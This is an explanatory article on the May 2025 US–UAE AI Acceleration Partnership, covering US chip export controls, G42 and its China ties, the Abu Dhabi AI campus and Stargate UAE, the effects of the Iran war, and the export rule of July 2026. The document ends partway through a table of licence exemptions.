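# The announcement of the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi, May 2025

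## US chip controls, the UAE and the officials involved

On 15 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for cooperation on artificial intelligence and other advanced technology. The same day, at the Qasr Al Watan palace, they unveiled plans for the UAE–US AI Campus, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power capacity. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus and US companies would help operate it, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

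Data centres on that scale need advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. US companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The Council on Foreign Relations describes that lead as a chokepoint, which the first Trump and Biden administrations both exploited through increasingly strict controls on sales to China and other "countries of concern". The UAE had money and cheap energy, but it could not get the chips in quantity without US government approval.

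### Export licences from 2023

The US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licensing requirement to countries where it saw a heightened risk of diversion, meaning the transfer of controlled technology to a buyer, user or country that the US has not approved. The requirement now applied to any country in the department's export-control groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither favoured group, and the law firm Kelley Drye used it as the example of a newly covered country in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. The list that another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2023), drew up for its clients also includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the other two stops on Trump's trip.

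The change took effect on 17 November 2023, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. From then on, companies sending advanced AI chips to Abu Dhabi had to apply for an export licence, the department's permission to ship a controlled product to a specific foreign buyer.

Few companies got a licence. Microsoft (2025) says it was one of them, and credits its work on the cybersecurity and national security conditions attached. Under Biden, it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, in a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. Nover (2024), citing Axios, wrote that one approval covered one of Microsoft's own facilities. In principle, there was also a second route. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a voluntary programme under which the government could approve data-centre operators in advance if they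 accepted rigorous compliance measures.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom could buy US chips freely, countries of concern such as China and Russia could not buy them at all, and most of the world, including the UAE, was in the middle tier.

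The rule would have capped the UAE and other middle-tier countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, or double that for a state that reached an agreement with the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company headquartered in one of these countries could have gone well above the cap if it became a "validated end user", because chips bought under that status would not have counted against the national total. Carnegie named G42 as the sort of firm that might apply. To qualify, a company would have had to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security and give assurances that it would not use the chips to violate human rights, for instance in large-scale surveillance.

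None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, the day Trump began his Gulf tour in Saudi Arabia, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that enforcement officials would not apply the rule. The bureau planned to issue a formal rescission and a replacement rule later. It objected partly on diplomatic grounds, saying the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

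The rescission removed a cap that had not yet taken effect and left the 2023 licensing requirement in place. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) states that, under older Biden-era rules, every sale of these chips to an Emirati or Saudi buyer still needed the government's consent. On 13 May the bureau also issued guidance on diversion tactics and warned about letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) advised clients that the guidance might itself trigger licensing requirements. A Commerce Department official told Axios, for *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, that in effect any of the deals announced that week would need the department's approval.

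Approval was slow. Microsoft, which says it was the first company to obtain licences for the UAE from the new administration, got them only in September 2025. A July 2026 rule lifted the licence requirement.

### G42, China and Microsoft

Washington hesitated over the UAE, which it counted as a partner, mainly because of G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls the company, which works in fields from AI and cloud computing to genomics. The fullest account of his search for chips is a September 2025 investigation by Lipton, Yaffe-Bellany and colleagues at The New York Times, which appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. They interviewed more than 75 people, many of them anonymously.

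Tahnoon first took his case to the Biden administration. Two former US officials told the Times that he met Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, aboard his yacht. Nvidia was keen to sell its chips to the UAE, but Biden's national security staff and some intelligence officials had serious doubts, because the UAE had held joint exercises with the Chinese military and G42 had wide-ranging partnerships with Chinese technology companies. Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, recalled telling Tahnoon that he could not share technology with both the United States and China and would have to choose between them.

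Officials feared that someone might ship the chips on to China, or that a Chinese customer might rent time on them over the internet while they stayed in Abu Dhabi. Customs checks can't prevent remote use, which is one reason licence conditions mattered so much. They could bind a data centre's operator long after the chips had arrived.

G42's Chinese links included the telecoms and chip company Huawei and the genomics firm BGI. G42 said in late 2023 that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News's *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites press reports that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems and reached an understanding with the Commerce Department to scale back in China.

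Whether G42 fully cut its ties with China is still disputed. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites press accounts that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. It also cites a Financial Times story that US intelligence had caught G42 providing technology used to improve Chinese missiles. That allegation is secondhand and rests on unpublished intelligence. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, Bloomberg, 2025) reports that some Pentagon officials doubted the company would ever separate entirely from China. G42 told the Times that it was committed to safeguards, auditing and coordination with the Americans.

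The Biden administration's compromise was based on a deal between Microsoft and G42. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The investment was accompanied by an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between the two companies, which they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cyber and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud provider establishes who its customers are and who is using its computers. In return G42 got access to a small number of advanced chips, with limits on what it could do with them.

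The UAE sought a general policy that would let it buy the most advanced chips in bulk. According to the Times, it also suggested a plan for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to build a factory in the Emirates. Several senior US officials refused to support the factory, and the May deal did not include it.

### The officials and the talks of spring 2025

Tahnoon led the Emirati side. He is a brother of the country's president and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and besides advising on national security he chairs both the state's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council and the board of G42. The man asking for chips on behalf of the UAE was therefore also the head of the company that stood to receive many of them. (He had a further connection to the American side, a reported stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company; Fortune (2026) carries a denial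 that the investment had anything to do with chips.)

Sheikh Tahnoon was in Washington from 17 to 20 March 2025, where he met Trump, senior officials and the heads of technology companies. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan Engages with U.S. Tech Leaders* (2025) lists AI exports among the subjects. The UAE then pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Bloomberg reported that the pledge helped the Emirati pitch.

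Trump hosted Tahnoon for dinner that week with much of the cabinet. His administration had not yet settled on a chip policy. David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, was promoting what he and his colleagues called an "America First" chips plan, which would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. The Times judges that the firings shifted the debate in the UAE's favor. That may well be right, since they removed a leading opponent, but there is no evidence that chips were the reason for the firings. Loomer said her objection to Feith had nothing to do with chips.

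David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became a key figure after Feith's departure. The Times reported that from late April he argued in meetings, one of them with Emirati diplomats present, that chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited with appropriate safeguards. But the White House said he joined the negotiations only in May. On 13 May, Hawkins and colleagues described him as central to the talks.

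His movements before the ceremony are better documented. He spent several days in the UAE ahead of Trump's trip and met Tahnoon there, and both men posted about the meeting on X, as Combs reported in *Sheikh Tahnoon meets top White House crypto and AI adviser David Sacks* (2025). Sacks wrote that the United States had to make itself the "partner-of-choice" for its friends or others would fill the gap. On Tuesday 13 May he said in Riyadh that the Biden-era controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", according to a Reuters report published by KSL as *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The US Department of Commerce named only the two presidents as present at the unveiling in Abu Dhabi two days later, but the Times places Sacks at Qasr Al Watan with Trump, Tahnoon and Steve Witkoff, the US envoy to the Middle East.

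Sacks argued that Gulf money would build some country's AI industry and that it should be America's. His critics inside the government mostly objected that the US was getting too little in return. They had hoped for a guarantee up front that the UAE would cancel its military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies, and some felt that his open enthusiasm had weakened their leverage to get it. Sacks replied that further demands could prevent a deal and that later talks would settle the security terms. Two people told the Times that Witkoff pressed for an agreement before the president travelled. The White House said that Witkoff was briefed on the chip talks but did not participate.

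Sacks's role also raised an ethics question, because early investors in his firm, Craft Ventures, included an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that Tahnoon now oversees. On 31 March the White House counsel signed a waiver that let Sacks work on decisions affecting his holdings. The White House said that he had no financial interest in the UAE deal. In March 2026, still in the post and still in favour of the deal, Sacks called the decision to sell chips to the UAE a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

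Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had the most important power after the ceremony because his department issues the export licences. He had met Tahnoon in March, and he spoke for the US government in the official announcement on 15 May. His department still moved cautiously. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that for a time after Trump's visit, Lutnick had issued no export licences, while Microsoft nearly ran out of capacity in the country.

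His Emirati counterpart on the economic side was Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chairman of the UAE's Executive Affairs Authority. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) identifies the two men as appointed to initiate a broader economic framework, which the governments agreed to on 16 May 2025, the day after the AI announcement. The accounts of the chip negotiations do not mention Al Mubarak.

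Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, hosted Trump and stood with him at the unveiling. According to the same accounts, Sheikh Mohamed's brother did the bargaining. At the palace, Sheikh Mohamed told Trump that the partnership had "taken a significant leap forward since you assumed office". Trump, beside a scale model of the planned data centres, praised him as a man of vision and thanked "your wonderful brother".

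## The campus unveiled in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025

The unveiling took place during an evening of state-visit ceremonies, and AI was a small part of the speeches. At about 8:50 p.m. the two presidents made formal remarks at Qasr Al Watan. The official transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), shows Sheikh Mohamed listing artificial intelligence as one of five areas in which relations had advanced. Trump talked about military recruitment, the price of eggs and investment in the United States, including "AI plants". Neither man mentioned the campus. Sheikh Mohamed then presented Trump with the Order of Zayed, the UAE's highest civil decoration.

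In a photo caption, *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) identifies the scale model as the "UAE-US AI Cluster". The Emirati account of the evening, *UAE, US Presidents discuss strategic partnership, regional developments* (UAE Embassy, 2025), reports that the two presidents celebrated the launch of a one-gigawatt cluster inside a larger campus. So the launch was of the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

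It is less clear exactly who stood around the model. The embassy's list of attendees covers the talks between the presidents, and includes Sheikh Tahnoon, Vice President Sheikh Mansour, the crown princes of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and the foreign and interior ministers. Trump spoke to his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, during the formal remarks. Combs's *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also at the ceremony. It calls the event a "signing ceremony", though neither government's press release mentions a signature.

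Trump returned to the subject the next morning while touring an exhibition of Emirati investments at the palace. "There's nothing like that anywhere in the world," he said of the previous night's presentation (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks During a Tour of the U.S.-U.A.E. Investment Exhibit*, 2025). He called the United States "the big beneficiary", then talked about the similar and even bigger sites he expected at home and how fast his administration was issuing permits for power plants. Lutnick, also there, said that AI needed power and that the administration would try to double America's capacity.

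Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, joked that in the UAE Einstein's formula was now "E = I", meaning energy equals intelligence. That is a fair description of the business, since the country mainly offers AI companies electricity. Xiao then told Trump that he had unveiled "the largest intelligence battery to be built outside the United States", and spent the rest of his time on G42's work in health care. At the end of the tour Trump said that others had been wooing his hosts, "but there's no more wooing". Neither man gave a cost or an opening date for the campus.

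### The campus as described

The US Department of Commerce said in a press release on the night of the unveiling that the site would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) and include a science park alongside the data centres. It said the partners were "breaking ground" on the first phase, a one-gigawatt data centre. The department did not name any of the US companies that would help G42 run the campus.

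The computing capacity was reserved for US hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that run very large cloud data centres) and other approved cloud providers, which would sell services across the region. According to the department, nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Users closer to a data centre experience shorter delays. The release also presents the campus as a way to serve the "Global South".

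Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity, a mix that the department said would minimise carbon emissions. The claim is hard to assess because the department did not give each source's share, and gas could supply a little of the power or most of it. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand at full capacity.

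The site's reported size had changed by December 2025, when The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gave it as 19.2 square kilometres, or about 7.4 square miles. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres by satellite, dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to 9 June 2025, more than three weeks after the "breaking ground" ceremony.

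### Two versions of the press release

The Emirati state news agency, WAM, published its own text on the same day under nearly the same headline, and the embassy in Washington posted it as UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Most sentences match the American release almost word for word. These are the differences of substance, along with one phrase that stayed the same:

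| Passage | US Department of Commerce | WAM, as posted by the UAE Embassy |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | "Breaking ground on 1GW AI Datacenter" | "Phase 1" in the headline, with no size |
| Site | 10 square miles | Absent |
| Reach | Nearly half of the world's population, within 3,200 km | Nearly half of the world's population, with no distance |
| Diversion | The UAE is implementing "stringent measures to prevent diversion" | Absent |
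| Access to computing | The two countries will "enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols to regulate access" | The two countries will "regulate access" |
| Tahnoon's first words | "Today's agreement is a testament to the ongoing collaboration" | "Today's unveiling of this campus is a testament to the ongoing collaboration" |
| Lutnick's first words | "Today's agreement launches an historic middle eastern partnership" | "The announcement of the campus launches a historic Middle Eastern partnership" |
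| Lutnick on security | "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology" | Absent |
| Lutnick's last sentence | "this agreement is a major milestone" | "this agreement is a major milestone" |

The rest of the two officials' statements is the same in both. Tahnoon's is about the UAE as a hub for research and sustainable development. Lutnick's is about American control: American companies would operate the data centres and sell "American-managed cloud services", and the deal would spread American technology in pursuit of "U.S. AI dominance". (He goes further here than his own department's main text, which has American companies as partners in operating the campus.)

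Someone made some of the changes on purpose. The same two officials, speaking on the same day, welcome an "agreement" in one text and an unveiling or announcement in the other, and the Emirati version omits every reference to diversion and know-your-customer checks. Other cuts look like ordinary trimming, such as the 3,200 kilometres, which nobody had a political reason to remove. The deliberate edit also seems to have been narrow. WAM kept "dominance" and the line that reserves the computing for American hyperscalers and approved providers, which an editor who wanted to play down American control in general would have cut first.

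Most likely, both texts came from one draft that used "agreement" throughout, and the Emirati editor missed the last instance. This is a guess, and the Commerce Department could equally have added the security passages to a shorter joint draft.

The comparison doesn't establish that the UAE had refused the security terms or that there was no agreement. Other Emirati sources suggest otherwise. Combs, writing for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, quoted Lutnick's sentence on security guarantees and Tahnoon's phrase "today's agreement". Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington wrote in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) that the two countries had unveiled "a landmark agreement" and that approved Emirati buyers would accept audits and oversight by both governments. The statement was public, though American officials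 were an obvious audience because it was in English and on the embassy's website. The safest reading is that on 15 May the two governments had not settled on a common public description of what they had done. A press release is poor evidence of whether they had settled the terms.

### Stargate UAE

The American partners were named a week later, on 22 May 2025, when G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced, with Sheikh Mohamed present, that they would build Stargate UAE, a computing cluster on the new campus. Tahnoon and the two crown princes also attended this launch, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website.

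Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres, and it began in the United States that January. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi project as the first Stargate site abroad and the first partnership under "OpenAI for Countries", a scheme to help governments build AI capacity in coordination with Washington. The cluster would have one gigawatt of capacity, and OpenAI expected 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. In exchange, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and it thanked Trump for making the agreement possible.

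Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is the developer. In October 2025 G42 said that construction was "well under way" and that it expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that the first fifth of the project was on schedule for 2026 and that G42 was in advanced talks with companies including Google, Microsoft and AMD.

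Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who holds a government post and also runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, made the most specific promise. He told a conference that December that the first 200 megawatts would be ready "at some point in the third quarter of next year". He showed a time-lapse video and gave figures of more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, and steelwork weighing one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower. The National reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the site.

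In June 2026, after a meeting between Al Mubarak and Lutnick, the UAE Embassy announced that the campus's "first 500MW" would come online by the end of the year. The embassy did not explain how this related to the earlier figure of 200 megawatts. It may have been counting the whole campus, with Stargate UAE supplying 200 megawatts and other buildings the remaining 300. But Emirati officials have not consistently distinguished between the two. A second copy of Al Otaiba's statement, with the same date, has "5GW UAE-US AI Campus" wherever the first has "Stargate UAE", and so gives the 200 megawatts as a figure for the campus.

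Satellite images give some reason to doubt the higher figure of 500 megawatts. In November 2025 Epoch AI saw two partly built halls, which it rates at 100 megawatts each, and no clear sign of more. It estimates that a hall takes about a year and a half to build. Reaching 500 megawatts would have required three more in little over a year, unless the embassy was counting buildings elsewhere on the site that Epoch was not tracking. None of the project's partners has since repeated the figure.

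### The Iran war

By the time the embassy published that figure, the campus was in a war zone. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

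Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that Iran's armed forces had released a video in April naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The partners had never made the location public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

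Six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the rest of the campus. Four said the project would now probably be a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and two sources said those holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign included air defences, with drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment.

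An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans said Stargate UAE would go ahead at its existing site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters put its cost at $30 billion, but could not determine how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan or how dispersal would affect costs and timing.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned", and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with the security standards for critical infrastructure. G42 did not deny the sources' account. Its reply is consistent with what they said about the first phase and does not rule out what they said about the later ones. OpenAI reported "good progress" and did not address the redesign either. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond.

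Dispersal would undo part of the May 2025 plan, which put five gigawatts on a single site. A single site next to an air base is easy to find and target. The UAE could still reach five gigawatts with scattered buildings, but each would need its own power connection, cooling and defences. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had sold themselves as safe havens. He thought hardening the infrastructure was vital.

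The war doesn't seem to have stopped construction. State-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to unnamed sources in Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The war may even have helped the UAE get chips. After the UAE aided the American campaign, the US cleared it to buy them in bulk, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

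The project appears to have missed Al Mubarak's third-quarter target. On 11 September Reuters reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due "this year". Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, listed the project as under construction, with no capacity in operation. By early December 2026 there was no public report of an opening.

Epoch projects that the first two buildings will be running from 1 December 2026. It bases this date on a satellite image from November 2025, before the war, and on a comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was running more than a year late. On the same basis, Epoch expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, several months earlier than G42 estimated in October 2025, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion.

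## The terms of the government agreement and the chips it concerned

The campus depended on an agreement that the two governments described in two quite different ways. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*, a fact sheet dated 15 May 2025, gives the first description. It says the two countries "signed an AI agreement today", under which the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE would also align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, including strong protections against diversion. The fact sheet does not mention the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership by name.

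The second is a four-paragraph joint statement, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which the U.S. Department of Commerce also released verbatim. In it, the governments say they "have agreed to establish" the Partnership, based on "a set of joint commitments". The United States would facilitate deeper technology cooperation, including the one-gigawatt data centre. The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and would set up a working group within 30 days to carry out these commitments.

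The White House and joint lists of terms hardly overlap. The matching pledge and the promise on diversion appear only in the White House list, while the investment process and the working group appear only in the joint one. Neither list commits the United States to sell any chips.

Later American statements support the word "signed", which the State Department used in March 2026 and the Commerce Department in July 2026. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* also includes a photograph that, according to its caption, shows Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak signing an agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May while the two presidents and Jensen Huang look on. But the caption describes an agreement to build the campus and identifies Al Mubarak as head of the sovereign fund Mubadala, not as a government official, so it is unclear whether this is the document in the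 fact sheet.

Neither government appears to have published the agreement's text, so outsiders can't tell whether it legally binds either country. It is probably a political understanding, given the words "framework" and "agreed to establish". In practice, each side had leverage, since Washington could refuse export licences and Abu Dhabi could withhold its money.

### The matching pledge

The pledge to match Emirati data centres with American ones is the most concrete term in either document, but its wording is loose. "Invest in, build, or finance" could cover anything from owning a data centre outright to lending part of the cost. The White House gave no deadline and did not say whether projects already under way would count. An earlier draft may have been stricter. Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail, that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the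 United States for every one it built in the UAE.

Taken literally, the pledge to match all five gigawatts of the campus would cost about $150 billion, based on Reuters' later figure of $30 billion for the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE. That is roughly a tenth of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had already promised to invest in the United States.

American officials made chip sales conditional on the pledge. Just Security cites reports that the Commerce Department authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment promises. In July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The UAE Embassy points to Core42, G42's cloud computing company, which is tripling its data-centre capacity in the United States. Neither government seems to have published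 the matching capacity in megawatts, so there is no way to check whether the UAE's investment in American capacity is keeping pace with what it builds at home.

### Security, investment and the working group

The White House did not specify which Emirati regulations would change or who would check the protections against diversion. One of Reuters' sources said the governments had left the security requirements and the definition of an advanced AI chip to a working group.

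Thirty days from the announcement would have been 14 June 2025, but that group held its first interagency meeting in Washington on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement and during the Iran war. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, had announced the meeting that Monday, saying that the agreement called for such a group and that current events made its work "even more meaningful". The governments may have established the group on paper earlier, since the joint statement set no date for a meeting. The Commerce Department had issued its first chip licences months before the group met, so the security terms for those chips must have come from somewhere else, most likely the licensing talks.

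The most detailed official description of the security arrangements is the State Department's account of the meeting, which the business-promotion site UAE Preferred reprints in full. It centres on G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", a system for controlling sensitive technology that both governments regard as a "gold-standard framework". G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture" to improve transparency and coordination. These descriptions come from the parties to the deal and do not specify what American officials would be able to see.

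The same account describes the American commitments as "ironclad", including continued access to US chips if the UAE could demonstrate "security compliance". Neither document of May 2025 went that far. The Emiratis wanted closer alignment with American standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", which leaves some doubt about how closely they would align.

The remaining term, easier investment in the United States, concerns the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The working group discussed investment screening, but the clearest change came indirectly, through the export rule of July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the rule may spare the UAE government some mandatory filings when it invests in American companies with critical technology. The law firm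 thinks only the government itself benefits. The rule's approval of government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, so it may not help the investment funds that were promised a smoother process by the two countries.

### Half a million chips a year

The only figures for chips in May 2025 came from unnamed sources. On the day of the announcement, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 through at least 2027, and possibly to 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. Reuters calculated that G42's share alone would give the country three or four times the computing power available to it under the Biden rules. The sources warned that the terms could still change, and one said that opposition inside the US government had grown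 over the previous day.

Trump was vaguer when he spoke to business leaders in Abu Dhabi the next day, and gave no quantity. He said the two countries had agreed to create "a path" for the UAE to buy some of the world's most advanced AI chips, calling it "a very big contract", according to Middle East Online's *Trump says UAE and US agree on path for Abu Dhabi*. The word "path" also fits the legal position better than "quota" would, because exporters still needed licences.

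The reported quota does fit the size of the campus. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, estimated that five gigawatts could power about 2.5 million advanced chips. Five billion watts divided by 2.5 million chips is 2,000 watts, or 2 kilowatts, for each chip and its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. At that rate:

- 500,000 chips, a full year's imports under the draft, need one gigawatt, the planned size of Stargate UAE;
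- 100,000 chips, G42's annual share, need 200 megawatts;
- 1.5 million chips, the total for 2025 to 2027, need three gigawatts.

Five years of imports would therefore fill the campus. The 2-kilowatt figure may be slightly low for newer chips. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. At that rate, a year's quota would need about 1.4 gigawatts. Either way, the draft implied adding a gigawatt or more of working capacity every year, and by late 2026 the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE had not opened.

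### The dispute over selling them

Sacks and Lutnick argued that the United States could verify where the chips were, and that selling them would keep the UAE on American technology when it might otherwise turn to China. Their plan relied heavily on American companies managing the data centres. This guards well against smuggling, because a company that runs a building knows when equipment leaves it, but less well against remote use, because catching that requires checking the customers as well as the hardware.

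Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators sent a letter urging the administration to reconsider its Gulf chip deals. The text is in Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’*. They objected that the deals lacked "clear and enforceable protections", and warned that the Chinese military might gain access to Gulf data centres and train models there for use against American troops. They had a point about the missing protections if Reuters' source was right that the two governments had not yet written the security requirements.

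The senators also worried about computing power moving abroad. Nvidia had warned that orders for its Blackwell chips were backlogged until the end of 2025, and the senators expected the Gulf orders to push American start-ups further down the queue. They wrote that, over the longer term, companies would build wherever the highest bidder was.

The matching pledge partly answers this, because the United States would gain data centres too if the UAE does pay for a gigawatt in America for every gigawatt at home. But those data centres would need chips of their own, so matching would have made the immediate shortage worse. The senators dismissed the Gulf's investment promises as "illusory" and did not discuss the matching pledge separately.

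Some of the administration's own officials shared the concern about China. Two months after Trump backed the deal in person, they were holding up the chip sale on national security grounds, and it might stay on hold unless the UAE accepted new terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by investingLive on 17 July 2025. Middle East Eye's account of the same report said they were also debating whether to sell directly to G42 at all, given its ownership and past ties to China.

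### Licences and deliveries

American companies received approval first. Microsoft says it received licences in September 2025, and the press reported the first approvals under the agreement on 9 October. Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* describes these approvals as tied to Emirati investment in the United States and notes that they excluded G42. Microsoft's account and the press reports may refer to some of the same licences.

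In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals required "rigorous security and reporting", and the Bureau of Industry and Security was to monitor compliance. G42's limit was about a third of its yearly share under the reported draft.

The first chips took another six months to arrive. In May 2026, a year after the ceremony, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had been delivered, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Neither the embassy nor Just Security gives the number of chips. Microsoft had been running Nvidia chips in the country since the Biden administration, so the embassy presumably meant the chips for G42.

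### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 a Commerce Department rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE from the restricted country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a favoured group that includes close American allies. The department cited the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as well as the May 2025 agreement.

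Ordinarily this would have ended the chip licence requirement, because the department does not enforce it for countries in A:5. The department instead wrote a special provision that keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts certain buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
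| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise |
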